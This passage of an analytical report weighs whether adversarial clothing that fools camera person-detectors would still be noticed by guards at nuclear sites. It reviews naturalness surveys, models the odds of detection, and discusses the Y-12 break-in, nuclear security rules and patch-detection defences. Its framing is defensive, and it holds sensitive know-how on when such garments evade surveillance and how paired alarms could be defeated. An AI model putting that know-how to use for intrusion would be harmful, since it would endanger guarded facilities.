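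How natural a pattern looked also depended on what it was on. In a side study, Li and colleagues asked 14 people which of ten pictures would look most natural on a car and another 14 which looked most natural by itself. The first group preferred a cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu, while the second preferred a flower, a bird and a cat. People may therefore rank patches differently when they see them by themselves, as in the survey by Lin and colleagues, than when they see them on clothes.

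Unlike most surveys, this one also recorded participants' gaze. They gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated and when it stayed more on the car. Li and colleagues suggest that designers could make an attack look more natural by steering people's gaze away from it. But the cause could run in either direction. A strange car may have held people's attention, or people who examined a car more closely may have found more wrong with it. One of the five camouflages was supposed to escape human attention, yet its gaze records were much like the others'.

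Participants also knew they would have to rate every car. The link between gaze and rating may be relevant to an operator who is already examining a person, but it doesn't show that a strange pattern would attract the attention of an operator who is busy with something else, as the viewers who missed the pirate were.

### From cars to people in clothes

Some of these findings probably apply to clothing. A printed pattern is harder to make out from farther away, whatever it is printed on, so a shirt that looks odd in a close-up may look ordinary from across a yard. The surface probably matters too. People expect a cartoon character on a T-shirt more than on work trousers, just as the participants had different preferences for pictures on cars.

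Members of the public would probably mark down a patterned shirt much less than a patterned car, because printed clothes are common and most cars are one colour. In a restricted area where everyone wears plain overalls, however, a patterned shirt would be unusual too.

The car study doesn't rule out an effect of surroundings beyond light, angle and distance. Its two backgrounds were a crossroads and a car park, where cars belong, so neither gave participants a reason to find a car out of place. A car on a hospital ward would be a fairer parallel to a camouflage shirt in a restricted area.

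A car also doesn't behave suspiciously by itself, whereas a guard sees a person's face, walk and badge as well as their clothes. Li and colleagues expected their methods to extend to other attacks, including adversarial T-shirts, but didn't test any.

### Spotting a changed picture

Researchers have also asked people to find the attack instead of rating it. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, showed 28 people 20 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture was untouched and the other contained an adversarial patch, made by the team's own method in ten pairs and by a rival method in the other ten. Participants could answer that the left picture was adversarial, the right one was, both were, or neither was. They picked out the altered picture in 4.2 percent of the pairs with the team's patches and 94.5 percent of the pairs with the rival's.

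All the participants had a background in machine learning, and 82 percent were familiar with adversarial attacks, so they should have been better than most people at this task. The 4.2 percent is impressive, but it depends partly on the possible answers, because anyone who saw no difference could choose "both clean". If participants had been forced to choose left or right, guessing alone would have given them about 50 percent. A vague impression that one picture looked wrong might have raised that further, but in this test a participant with such an impression could easily have chosen "both clean".

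The result is very weak evidence about fabric. The program chose a region of a particular photograph where texture would hide changes, then adjusted the brightness of the pixels there while keeping their base colour. The patch was hard to see because it was almost the same as the part of the picture it replaced. A shirt has no single photograph to blend into, since its wearer moves past different backgrounds in changing light. The attack also targeted software that classifies objects or recognises faces, not a person detector, and the participants judged digital images.

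Gate staff also never see a visitor beside an identical visitor in an unaltered shirt. If they did, they might well spot a natural-looking adversarial garment, but they would still need a reason to think the difference mattered.

### A survey that did ask about suspicion

*FlyTrap* (2025) comes closer to measuring a guard's suspicion. It describes an attack that uses a patterned umbrella against cameras that automatically follow a moving target. In the user study, 200 people watched a video of somebody holding an umbrella in a crowd on a dull, dry day. They said whether they had noticed this person and whether it was abnormal to use an umbrella in such weather. They also chose the most suspicious umbrella, if any, from the adversarial one and eight sold in shops. Anyone who chose one had to say why, and whether it could be used for something illegal.

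Only ten of the 200 chose the adversarial umbrella, and most of those ten thought its pattern was unusual but did not suspect bad intentions. Some of the other 190 could have found it suspicious but chosen an umbrella that looked even worse, so the result does not support the team's conclusion that 95 percent did not find it suspicious. About 22 people would have chosen the adversarial umbrella if all 200 had picked at random, so a count of ten suggests that it did not stand out as the worst of the nine.

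The team also accepts that the umbrella may be eye-catching, so the study is useful evidence that people can find a pattern conspicuous without finding it suspicious. But it doesn't show how they would react to the same umbrella beside a perimeter fence, where a guard would probably want to speak to its owner whatever the pattern.

### Letting a model stand in for people

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers use software to rate how natural a pattern looks. In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) scored vehicle camouflage with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures as well as text. They first compared its scores with those of 20 volunteers for seven kinds of pattern. The correlation was 0.60 (1 would be perfect agreement) when they asked only for a score, and 0.93 when they added step-by-step instructions and some scored examples.

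This is a good result for an inexpensive method, but the correlation rests on only seven averages. The examples given to the model also showed which look should score highly, since a plain purple bus had a score of 10 and a car with a colourful pattern had 0. Even with these examples, GPT-4o overrated one of the garish patterns most, compared with the volunteers. It gave the all-over clothing texture of 2022, pasted onto a vehicle, 4.50, while the volunteers gave it 2.26. Without the examples, the model gave it 6.82, the second-highest score of the seven.

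Xie and colleagues then had GPT-4o score 5,000 pictures, trained a smaller model to predict those scores, and used it to guide the program that designed their camouflage. Such a program can learn to exploit errors in the scores, and the results show some sign of this. GPT-4o rated the new camouflage above the best rival, 5.86 to 5.10, but the volunteers rated the rival slightly higher, 6.13 to 6.02.

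GPT-4o also rated the vehicle with no camouflage 5.23, lower than the camouflaged one. In photographs of a toy truck, it again rated the plain truck lower, at 4.89 compared with 6.07 for the camouflaged one. A guard is very unlikely to find a plain truck stranger than a camouflaged one. The ratings probably reflect how well a pattern blends into the background rather than how ordinary the vehicle looks.

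Naturalness scores from a model can help researchers discard obviously strange patterns before they pay for a survey. These scores can't show what a guard would do, because they aren't based on guards' decisions. Newer models may well match human ratings more closely than GPT-4o does, but they would still be predicting ratings rather than what guards do.

Simpler measures have a similar problem. *MVPatch* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines a naturalness score that is 100 for an exact copy of a picture chosen by the designer and 0 for patches of noise. The score measures only resemblance to that picture, so an exact copy of a lurid painting would score 100. The paper's example is an intruder who holds up a patch disguised as a Van Gogh. A guard would surely be suspicious of someone carrying a painting across the site, however faithful the copy.

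Li and colleagues compared several automatic measures with people's ratings of the naturalness of cars. The best existing measure, SSIM, which compares the structure of two pictures, had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with the ratings. A model that the team trained on the ratings and gaze records reached 0.75, but only 0.43 on photographs of a toy car. Even so, when the team used this model to guide the design of a camouflage, 11 people rated the result about 19 percent higher than the original.

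The panels don't agree with one another, either. Four of the car camouflages appear in more than one study:

| Camouflage | *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, reported naturalness | Li and colleagues, rating out of 5 | Xie and colleagues, volunteers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 60.4% | 2.30 | 2.55 |
| MeshAdv | 43.4% | 2.77 | – |
| UPC | 40.6% | 2.48 | 5.83 |
| CAMOU | 39.6% | 2.13 | 2.42 |

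The 2021 paper that introduced DAS found it the most natural-looking design in its survey, by 17 percentage points. In the other two studies, DAS was rated less natural than UPC, by a wide margin in one. The later teams had to reproduce or reapply the patterns, so they may not have tested identical cars. Still, if one panel's ratings predict another's this poorly, they are unlikely to predict what a guard does.

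### Why a good rating may not protect the wearer

A panel's average rating can obscure the one person who would have raised the alarm. Suppose ten guards all rate one shirt 5 out of 7, then give another shirt four 6s, five 5s and a single 1. Both shirts average 5. If a guard stops a wearer only when he would rate the shirt 1, none of the ten would stop someone in the first shirt, but one would stop someone in the second. If the wearer of the second shirt passes ten guards drawn at random from a large group in which one in ten would stop him, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

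Such differences between people are common. In the car study, the intraclass correlation was 0.22, so only about a fifth of the variation in ratings came from differences between the pictures, and the rest came from the raters and chance. Li and colleagues raised the figure to 0.34 by removing the ratings that agreed least with the others. That is reasonable when the aim is a stable average, but at a guarded site, the person who disagrees with everyone else may be the one who catches the intruder.

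The pictures in these surveys were also much clearer than most surveillance video. Lin and colleagues printed their patches 40 centimetres wide. At the two lower resolutions that the IAEA suggests, a patch that wide would be 10 or 50 pixels across on an operator's screen. Surveys with close-up pictures therefore probably exaggerate how strange a garment would look to an operator, though they exaggerate less for gate staff.

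Naturalness ratings can also overstate a guard's suspicion because participants know that their only task is to judge a pattern, while a guard has badges to check and vehicles to let in. Calling a shirt unnatural in a survey has no consequences, but stopping somebody holds up a queue and may embarrass a colleague, so a guard might ignore a shirt that he would have rated as unnatural.

Other differences have the opposite effect, making a guard more suspicious than a rater. Students and online volunteers don't know a particular site's dress norm and have no duty to report anyone who breaks it. A guard who fails to stop an intruder also faces far worse consequences than a volunteer who gives a generous rating. Ratings can therefore overstate or understate a guard's suspicion, and nobody has measured by how much, so no simple correction can turn a rating into a chance of being stopped.

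### An experiment with guards

The most direct way to answer this question is to collect naturalness ratings and guards' decisions for the same clothes. Researchers would need a dozen or more garments, some with garish adversarial patterns, some with natural-looking ones and some with ordinary prints. A few of the ordinary prints should be loud, because the car study suggests that people rate harmless decoration almost as low as an attack. Volunteers would rate photographs of all the garments in the usual way.

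As in the attention test proposed earlier, trained staff would then watch footage of people wearing these garments, without knowing what the footage was for. It would have the resolution of the site's own cameras and show both an entrance where people wear their own clothes and an area where nearly everyone wears overalls. The same actors would wear every kind of garment and walk the same routes, so that a nervous face or an odd gait couldn't explain differences in suspicion between garments. Most people in the footage would be real employees doing their work.

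The staff could ignore a person, look again, report him, or ask a patrol to challenge him. Each challenge should have a drawback, such as making the patrol unavailable for several minutes. Otherwise the staff could challenge everyone and appear perfectly alert.

For the same reason, the researchers would have to count false challenges. Suppose one operator challenges 40 percent of the people in adversarial garments and 2 percent of everyone else, while another challenges 60 percent and 30 percent. The second catches more wearers, but if 200 employees pass, he stops about 60 of them, which few sites could sustain for long, while the first stops about four.

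Ordinary clothes also provide the baseline. If staff challenge 30 percent of the people in garish garments, 12 percent of those in natural-looking ones and 10 percent of those in ordinary ones, the garish pattern has added 20 percentage points and the natural-looking one only 2. If they instead challenge 28 percent of the people in ordinary clothes, the garish pattern has added only 2 points, and something else about the actors probably made staff suspicious.

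The wearers have to be rare, so the experiment needs many sessions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between challenge rates of 10 and 20 percent, the researchers would need about 200 sightings of each kind of garment. With only one wearer of each kind in a session, 50 members of staff would have to do four sessions each. The number of sightings needed would actually be somewhat higher, because one person's decisions resemble one another and someone who has caught one strange shirt may start to look for more.

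The researchers could then compare the panel's average rating of each garment with the share of its wearers whom the staff challenged. Ratings might predict challenges at the entrance but not among people in overalls, where the dress norm matters more. Gate staff would need a separate in-person trial. If any guards are armed, the site would have to plan that trial as a controlled exercise, because sending an unannounced actor past them would be dangerous.

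## How often does anyone look when the software raises no alarm?

Guards and operators can become suspicious only of someone they look at, and software that misses a person gives them no reason to look. They may look anyway if a patrol passes or an operator happens to check that camera. How often they do largely determines whether a garish garment is self-defeating at a staffed site. The invented examples so far set the chance that someone looks at 40 percent, but it could be close to 100 percent at a staffed gate and close to zero on a remote stretch of fence.

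### The chance that the site notices

Let *m* be the chance that the software misses the wearer. Let *v* be the chance of unprompted viewing, which means that a guard or operator looks at him although no alarm has directed them to. Let *s* be the chance that someone who looks becomes suspicious and acts. The site overlooks the wearer only if the software misses him and nobody both looks and acts, so the chance that it notices him is

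P = 1 − *m*(1 − *v* · *s*)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the software misses the wearer of a garish garment 95 percent of the time, and someone who looks at him acts 90 percent of the time. For a natural-looking garment the figures are 75 and 20 percent, and for plain clothes 10 and 20 percent. If *v* is 0.2, the site's chance of noticing the garish garment is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9), or about 22 percent. Other values of *v* give these results:

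| Chance of unprompted viewing (*v*) | Garish | Natural-looking | Plain clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 28% | 90% |
| 0.28 | 29% | 29% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 34% | 91% |
| 1 | 91% | 40% | 92% |

The garish garment is the greater threat if nobody ever looks, because its pattern fools the software more often and its appearance doesn't matter. If somebody always looks, the software or staff notice it more than twice as often as the natural-looking one. The two are equal when 0.95(1 − 0.9*v*) = 0.75(1 − 0.2*v*), where *v* is the share of people missed by the software whom staff look at. This gives a *v* of about 0.28, so with these numbers the self-defeat argument fails at a site where staff look at fewer than about 28% of those people.

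At every value of *v* in the table, the site still notices plain clothes most often, as in the earlier example.

The crossing point depends heavily on the other figures. A gap of 20 percentage points between the two values of *m* may be too large, since the newest natural-looking patterns have lost little effectiveness in digital tests. If the software missed the natural-looking garment 90 percent of the time, the crossing point would fall to about 0.07, and even occasional patrols could make the garish garment easier to notice.

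Inattention has the opposite effect. If only 21 percent of those who looked noticed what the wearer had on, as with the pirate in the alley, *s* would fall to about 0.19 for the garish garment and 0.04 for the natural-looking one. Under constant viewing, the garish garment would then be noticed 23 percent of the time and the natural-looking one 28 percent. The garish garment would remain harder to notice at every value of *v*, so more viewing helps only if the viewers pay attention.

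### When the chances are not independent

The formula multiplies the software's chance of missing the wearer by the chance that people fail to catch him. That is correct only if the two are independent, and bad visibility can make both fail together. Suppose the weather is clear half the time and foggy the other half. The software misses a wearer 20 percent of the time in clear weather and 80 percent in fog, while guards catch him 60 percent of the time in clear weather and 20 percent in fog. On average, the software misses him 50 percent of the time and guards fail to catch him 60 percent of the time, so the formula puts the site's chance of catching him at 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70 percent. The actual chance is 92 percent in clear weather and 36 percent in fog, which averages 64 percent.

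The formula can also underestimate how well the site does. Adversarial patterns work best at close range, so the software's misses tend to happen when an operator can make out a garish print.

The software may also affect how often people look. An operator who trusts it may seldom check a camera that has raised no alarm, and a burst of alarms elsewhere can take up all of his attention. So *v* has to be the chance that someone looks while the software is raising no alarm. An average over the whole shift would be too high if it included looks prompted by alarms.

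### How large *v* might be

A large nuclear facility might have several hundred cameras and sensors, according to the IAEA's 2021 handbook. In another invented example, an operator has 200 cameras and eight screens, and each screen shows 25 cameras in turn for 10 seconds each. Each camera is therefore on a screen for 10 seconds in every 250. If the wearer takes 30 seconds to cross a camera's view, the chance that the camera comes up on a screen while he is in view is (30 + 10) ÷ 250, or 16 percent. If the operator glances at the right screen in time on half of those occasions, *v* is 0.08. If the glances were independent, four such cameras along the wearer's route would raise *v* to 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 0.28.

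The timing of a patrol also matters. The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018) compares the time an intruder needs to finish with the time the site needs to interrupt him once something has sensed him. A patrol that passes a spot once an hour, at an unpredictable minute, has a 20 percent chance of passing during the 12 minutes that an intruder spends there. If the response force needs five minutes to arrive, the patrol has to pass in the first seven minutes, and the chance of that is 7 ÷ 60, or about 12 percent.

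At night, a patrol may see the wearer without making out the print. According to the IAEA's handbook, a person needs about 1 lux to see an intruder, if their eyes have adjusted and the contrast is good, and considerably more to recognise an individual. In poor light, a garish garment may therefore arouse no more suspicion than a plain one.

None of the studies discussed here measured *v* at a nuclear site, and outsiders can't easily find it out. The Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) reports that American nuclear power plants increased their patrols under orders issued after the 2001 attacks, but the government protects the details. A site's own managers can learn more by comparing patrol records with the places and times that need cover, and many could probably log which cameras operators select when no alarm is active.

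### When another sensor directs the operator to the video

An operator may have a reason to look even when the person detector raises no alarm. If somebody cuts a fence that has a vibration sensor, the sensor sets off an alarm and the operator checks the video of that stretch, whatever the detector's score.

How odd the wearer's clothes look also matters much less, because the operator only has to decide whether a person set off the alarm.

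To include this in the formula, let *f* be the chance that the other sensor raises an alarm and *a* the chance that the operator assesses it correctly:

P = 1 − *m*(1 − *v* · *s*)(1 − *f* · *a*)

If *f* is 0.9, *a* is 0.95 and *v* is 0.2, the chance of noticing the garish garment rises from 22 to 89 percent. The chance of noticing the natural-looking one rises from 28 to 90 percent, which leaves almost no difference between them.

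This benefit depends on how the site combines its alarms. The IAEA's handbook describes pairs of sensors that raise an alarm only if both react, which reduces nuisance alarms from wind, wildlife and similar causes but also lowers the chance of sensing an intruder. If a site connected a fence sensor and a person detector this way, an adversarial garment that fooled the detector could also block the fence sensor's alarm. If the fence sensor reacted 90 percent of the time and the detector found the wearer of the garish garment 5 percent of the time, the pair would raise an alarm in 4.5 percent of intrusions, compared with 90.5 percent if either could raise it alone. Software that filters out false fence alarms is convenient, but the operator should still see the alarms it rejects, because otherwise the fence sensor is no longer an independent check.

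Other sensors also miss some cases. Someone who walks in through a gate with a valid badge doesn't set off a fence alarm. Inside, a site may switch off the alarms in an area while authorised staff are working there, which the handbook mentions as a way to reduce nuisance alarms. Watching the cameras without an alarm as a prompt therefore matters most where people come and go legitimately.

### What the IAEA and American rules require

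The IAEA's guidance is not binding on states, though many base their national rules on it. Its current recommendations, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), are being revised and may soon change. Case Lackner (2025) suggested changes in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, has urged member states to support its own proposals (NTI, 2026).

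The IAEA recommends that sites with the most sensitive material or the most serious sabotage risks have a central alarm station staffed at all times. Its 2018 guide also recommends sensors that complement one another, so that if an intruder tries to defeat one, the others can detect the attempt. It suggests adding random or continuous human surveillance, partly because an intruder can't easily plan around it. In effect, the IAEA is advising sites to raise *v* and make it unpredictable.

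A staffed alarm station doesn't guarantee that anyone is watching a particular camera. The workshop text *A State's Physical Protection Regime* reproduces the IAEA's definition of the station as a place for "complete and continuous alarm monitoring, assessment and communication". The handbook includes camera surveillance among the station's functions, but the primary tasks it gives the staff are to monitor alarms, make sure that someone assesses each one, and start a response. All three tasks begin with an alarm, so an operator could do them conscientiously and still rarely look at a camera that hasn't raised one.

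In the United States, the main rules for power reactors are in section 73.55 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*. Some newer plants may instead be able to follow a more flexible set of rules that the government added in March 2026, under the heading *Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). In general terms, section 73.55 requires the following:

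| Function | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| Detection | Be able to detect unauthorised people at all times, and detect an attempt to cross the protected area's perimeter before it succeeds |
| Assessment | Staff two alarm stations continuously, assess every alarm, and provide video from before and after each perimeter alarm |
| Patrols | Check the protected area and vital equipment periodically, with random patrols of some areas |
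| Access control | Confirm identity and authorisation, search people, have them display photo badges, and escort visitors at all times |

These rules make it hard for a garment to defeat the whole system. A person detector may miss the wearer, but perimeter sensors, badge checks and searches don't depend on the detector's score. An escort also looks at a visitor far more often than a camera operator would.

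The rules are less strict for the land outside the protected area. The plant must keep that land under continuous surveillance, but may use patrols, video technology or both. Section 73.55 doesn't specify how often a person must look at each camera's feed. A plant that relied mainly on person-detection software there could have a low *v*, although its security plan, which is not public, may be stricter.

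Routine tests may not reveal the problem either. The plant must test its intrusion alarms at least every seven days. If a person detector were one of them, an employee walking past in ordinary clothes would set it off, and it would pass the test without anyone learning how it performs against an adversarial garment. The rules also require extra protection when equipment is degraded or out of order, but a detector with this weakness would appear to be working normally.

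### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for the American nuclear weapons programme. As a government site, it isn't subject to the reactor rules. In 2012 it planned to spend about 150 million dollars on security. Before dawn on 28 July that year, three trespassers cut through three fences, reached a building that holds highly enriched uranium, and defaced it. The break-in didn't involve adversarial clothing, but it is relevant because the staff didn't recognise an intrusion even though the alarms worked.

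The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports that staff knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to the scene. One officer checked the area with a type of camera that the procedures didn't allow for this purpose. He didn't notice the trespassers, who were in the picture cutting a fence. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.

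The trespassers then beat on the building's wall with a hammer. Officers heard it and assumed it was maintenance. They told investigators that workers often turned up in the dark without warning. The office in charge of the shift confirmed that people worked early in the morning, but said there was an approval process that involved the guard force. The investigators could not reconcile the two accounts. Even the officer who eventually drove to the scene said he hadn't noticed the trespassers until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

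False alarms probably contributed. A senior official told investigators that these alarms and the habit of sending officers to check places where equipment had failed might have made the guard force complacent. Broken cameras also delayed the assessment. Yet a government review two months earlier had found that the site's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The Office of Inspector General didn't dispute this, but pointed out that the review had covered only the alarm system, not how staff interpreted the alarms.

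Such a failure lowers *a* in the formula. If *a* fell from 0.95 to 0.3 in the fence example and the fence sensor worked as before, the site's chance of noticing would fall from 89 to 43 percent for the garish garment and from 90 to 47 percent for the natural-looking one.

The break-in shows how readily people accept an innocent explanation when one is available. An officer who takes hammering before dawn for maintenance could easily take a strange shirt for a contractor's bad taste, so the value of 0.9 for *s* in the garish example may be far too high. One break-in can't show how often guards make such mistakes, however, and investigators write long reports about failures, not about the nights when a guard checks an alarm properly.

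### What a site can change

The simplest way to raise *v* is to make someone responsible for looking. An operator who handles every alarm will tend to leave quiet cameras until last, so a busy site could have someone else check them for part of each shift. Patrols at random times would also raise *v*.

New technology can lead a site to cut back on unprompted viewing. Y-12's contractor had ended its nightly patrols inside the site and reduced its roving patrols after being told to plan for a smaller security budget. Officials at headquarters attributed the cuts mainly to changes in the site's layout and to new and better technology. A site that installs person-detection software may be tempted to make similar cuts, and would then lose unprompted viewing just as it came to depend more on software that a garment can fool.

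More viewing does little against a natural-looking garment, however, because the people who look usually see nothing wrong. In the first example, doubling *v* from 0.28 to 0.56 would raise the chance of noticing it only from 29 to 33 percent. Changing what guards look for would help much more. If *s* rose from 0.2 to 0.7 while *v* stayed at 0.28, the chance would reach 40 percent, the same as with constant viewing and *s* still at 0.2.

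A duty to challenge could have this effect if it depended on authorisation instead of appearance. Where everyone must display a badge, a missing one is a good reason to stop someone, whatever he is wearing. A guard or colleague who asks to see a badge doesn't have to decide whether a print looks natural, and asking is less awkward when everyone expects it. The duty should also apply to noises and unexpected work. At Y-12, a call to confirm that maintenance staff were due at the building might have exposed the mistake.

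An employee who means harm can show a genuine badge, so to catch him, colleagues also have to ask whether he has a reason to be there at that time. Escorts and supervisors can judge this better than an operator who sees him on a screen for a few seconds.

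## Can software notice the garment that a guard overlooks?

Software may detect a pattern that looks ordinary to a guard. Patch-finding software searches an image for regions that resemble adversarial patches, or for signs that something in the image has disrupted a vision model. It can then alert the guard, giving him a reason to look at a camera even though the person detector has raised no alarm. The alert also draws his attention to the clothes, which matters most when the garment looks natural.

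Researchers designed most of these tools to help the person detector find the wearer rather than to alert a guard. The tool blurs or blacks out the region it has marked, then passes the picture to the detector. Published results therefore mostly show how well the detector finds people afterwards, not how often an alert would be correct.

### What the software looks for

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides patch-finding tools into two kinds. Image-analysis tools measure a property of the picture, such as how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, and mark the regions where it is unusually high. Model-assisted tools use a neural network trained on pictures with known patches.

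Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, is an image-analysis tool that compares brightness within squares of four pixels. If black is 0 and white is 1, comparing the left and right columns gives ½(1 + 1 − 0 − 0) = 1 for a square with a black left column and a white right column, and 0 for a square of plain wall. The tool also compares top with bottom and one diagonal with the other. It then merges each square into one larger pixel and repeats the process, so it can detect large blotches as well as fine speckle.

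The team compared a garish patch and the 2022 all-over texture with 16 random crops from photographs of pedestrians. Both adversarial patterns had significantly larger brightness differences than the crops at five of the six scales. But a random crop is more likely to show a wall or a road than a loud shirt, so this comparison doesn't show that the method can tell an attack from an ordinary print.

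In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for regions that don't belong in the scene. They argue that a patch has little to do with the meaning of its surroundings, and that its image quality differs because somebody made it separately. The difference in quality is probably a weaker sign on a real garment, since one camera records the shirt and the scene together.

Other tools test how the detector responds. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), the software adds a fragile digital object, called a canary, to the camera's picture. If the detector fails to find the canary, the software treats the picture as an attack. This method depends on a pattern's effect on the detector, so a natural look should protect the wearer less.

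An earlier method, in *We Can Always Catch You* (2021), filters the picture to weaken any patch, then runs the detector again so that it can find a person the patch had hidden. A site could run the detector on both the original and filtered pictures and alert the operator when a person appears only in the filtered one. An ordinary loud shirt should cause few false alerts, because the detector would normally find its wearer in both.

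### Why natural-looking patterns are harder to find

Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to fine detail. In their measurements, natural-looking patches resembled ordinary pictures in fine detail more closely than garish patches did.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found little difference in fine detail between garish and natural-looking patches. But when it measured how different the patches appear to a neural network, the garish ones were fairly similar to one another, while the natural-looking ones were further apart. Training a tool on garish patches therefore teaches it roughly what the next one will look like, but doesn't help it much with a patch that looks like a dog or a peacock.

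This explanation is more encouraging for defenders, because they can train a tool on a wider range of patches. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on a larger collection, the detector's AP for people with the 2023 diffusion-model patches rose from 71.37 to 85.71 percent. It also rose from 50.21 to 70.89 percent for the garish T-shirt pattern of 2019, which was not in the new collection. Evidently, unfamiliar patterns can be hard to find even when they are garish.

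The same study may exaggerate how much a natural look hinders the tools. Six of them raised the detector's AP by an average of 29 percentage points against the Leuven patch, but by only 3 against the natural-looking patches of 2021. Without any defence, however, AP was already 73.48 percent with the natural-looking patches, compared with 33.89 percent with the Leuven patch, so the tools had much less lost AP to recover.

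A better measure of an alert is how closely the marked area matches the real patch. By this measure, NAPGuard scored 65.18 percent on the garish Leuven patch and 10.59 percent on the natural-looking patches. PAD, which doesn't learn from examples of patches, scored only 21.35 percent on the Leuven patch but did no worse on the natural-looking ones, scoring 25.45 percent.

### NAPGuard

NAPGuard was an early attempt to find natural-looking patches specifically. Wu and colleagues assembled 9,266 pictures containing 25 different patches, 15 natural-looking and 10 not, and used 5,617 of the pictures for training and the rest for testing. They trained a detector based on YOLOv5 to find only patches, adding sharpened copies of the pictures so that it would learn to find a patch among equally detailed surroundings. Before searching a new picture, the software smooths some of the natural detail.

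The table gives the AP for finding the patch, so a higher value means a better defence. Ad-YOLO is an older tool that detects patches and ordinary objects together. The basic patch detector is NAPGuard without the team's two additions.

| Pattern | Ad-YOLO | Basic patch detector | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven patch, 2019 (garish) | 47.69% | 87.83% | 96.95% |
| T-shirt pattern, 2019 (garish) | 35.89% | 42.07% | 69.53% |
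| All-over texture, 2022 (garish) | 77.03% | 69.51% | 94.20% |
| Natural-looking patches, 2021 | 34.04% | 68.00% | 88.27% |
| Diffusion-model patches, 2023 (natural-looking) | 40.51% | 54.48% | 98.66% |

NAPGuard's AP averaged 91.00 percent on all the natural-looking patches, including a third design, and 90.26 percent on the garish ones, so it had practically closed the gap between them. Nearly all of the improvement over the basic detector came from the change in training.

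*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard's AP fell from 99.46 percent on one familiar collection of pictures to between 43 and 58 percent on four unfamiliar ones.

### What has followed it

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on 94 kinds of patch. Averaged over 11 detectors, the AP for people was 30.74 percent with no defence, 75.94 with NAPGuard, 76.12 with PAD and 76.53 with NutNet, which uses a generative model to locate patches. NutNet also had the best worst-case result, at 55.79 percent. PAD took about 30 seconds per picture, long enough for an intruder to leave the camera's view.

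NAPGuard was still the best at locating patches, although NutNet did more to restore the detector's performance. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by how well the detector finds people afterwards. That is sensible for a tool that repairs pictures, but marking the right spot may matter more if the tool is meant to alert an operator.

Clothes patterned from neck to ankle are a harder test. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (October 2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported that one outfit defeated nine defences in filmed tests, with an attack success rate of at least 64.84 percent against each. NAPGuard was one of the nine, and it did not change the attack success rate.

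Some of the same researchers then developed ASD. They tested it on existing films of two other outfits. They also tried adversarial training, which means training the person detector itself on altered pictures so that they fool it less. These are some of the resulting AP values for people:

| Defence | All-over texture, 2022 (garish) | Camouflage, 2023 (natural-looking) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 5.94% |
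| NAPGuard | 12.96% | 4.62% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing, 2019 | 0.44% | 98.83% |
| ASD | 85.94% | 18.95% |
| Adversarial training | 99.01% | 100% |
| ASD and adversarial training | 100% | 100% |

ASD alone restored detection of people in the garish outfit but not of most people in camouflage, as one would expect if natural-looking patterns are harder to find. Local Gradients Smoothing, which suppresses sharp changes between pixels, had the opposite result, and the paper doesn't explain why.

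The perfect scores should be treated with some caution because both outfits targeted a detector without defences. In digital tests against patterns designed to defeat the combined defence, AP was 70.08 percent for the garish texture and 54.64 percent for the camouflage. That was better than any earlier defence in the comparison, but far from complete protection. The full version of ASD took 57 milliseconds per picture on one graphics card, so one card could check about 17 cameras once a second.

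Noisy images are another difficulty. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) introduces a dataset that combines patches with random image noise, because earlier work had done little to address the two together. A camera at night may produce similar noise, which could hide an adversarial pattern or cause a false alarm in a tool that looks for fine contrast.

### False alerts from ordinary clothes

Zhang and colleagues say in the ASD paper that wrongly marking a conspicuous T-shirt pattern is not a major concern, because the pattern matters little for finding the person. This is reasonable when the software only blurs the shirt, but a false alert takes up an operator's time.

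The closest published evidence on patterned clothes comes from the 2025 test, in which Zhang and colleagues also dressed simulated people in random textures. The detector's AP for them was 88.52 percent without a defence and 87.35 percent with NAPGuard. With an older tool called SAC it fell to 48.46 percent, presumably because SAC removed so much of the harmless texture that the detector lost the person. A badly chosen tool could therefore make the detector miss an employee in a loud shirt. But random textures aren't ordinary prints, and these results don't show what share of harmless shirts would cause an alert.

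Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. Suppose 1,000 people a day pass a camera, 300 of them in patterned clothes, and the software wrongly flags a harmless pattern in 0.1 percent of frames. If the camera captures 20 independent frames of each person, the software will flag 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent, of the 300. That is six false alerts a day, or about 1,500 in a year of 250 working days. After so many false alerts, the operator might well dismiss a real adversarial garment too.

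### Plain issued workwear

A site can reduce false alerts by issuing plain workwear. If only 10 of the 1,000 people wore visible patterns, the same software would raise a false alert about once every five days. The site could then make the software more sensitive. Even if it wrongly marked harmless patterns in 1 percent of frames, ten times as often as before, it would raise fewer than two false alerts a day. Greater sensitivity should help most with natural-looking patterns, which a less sensitive setting is likely to miss.

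Workwear also makes any print easier for guards to spot. An intruder who wears the issued overalls avoids this problem but gives up the adversarial pattern, so the person detector can find him like anyone else.

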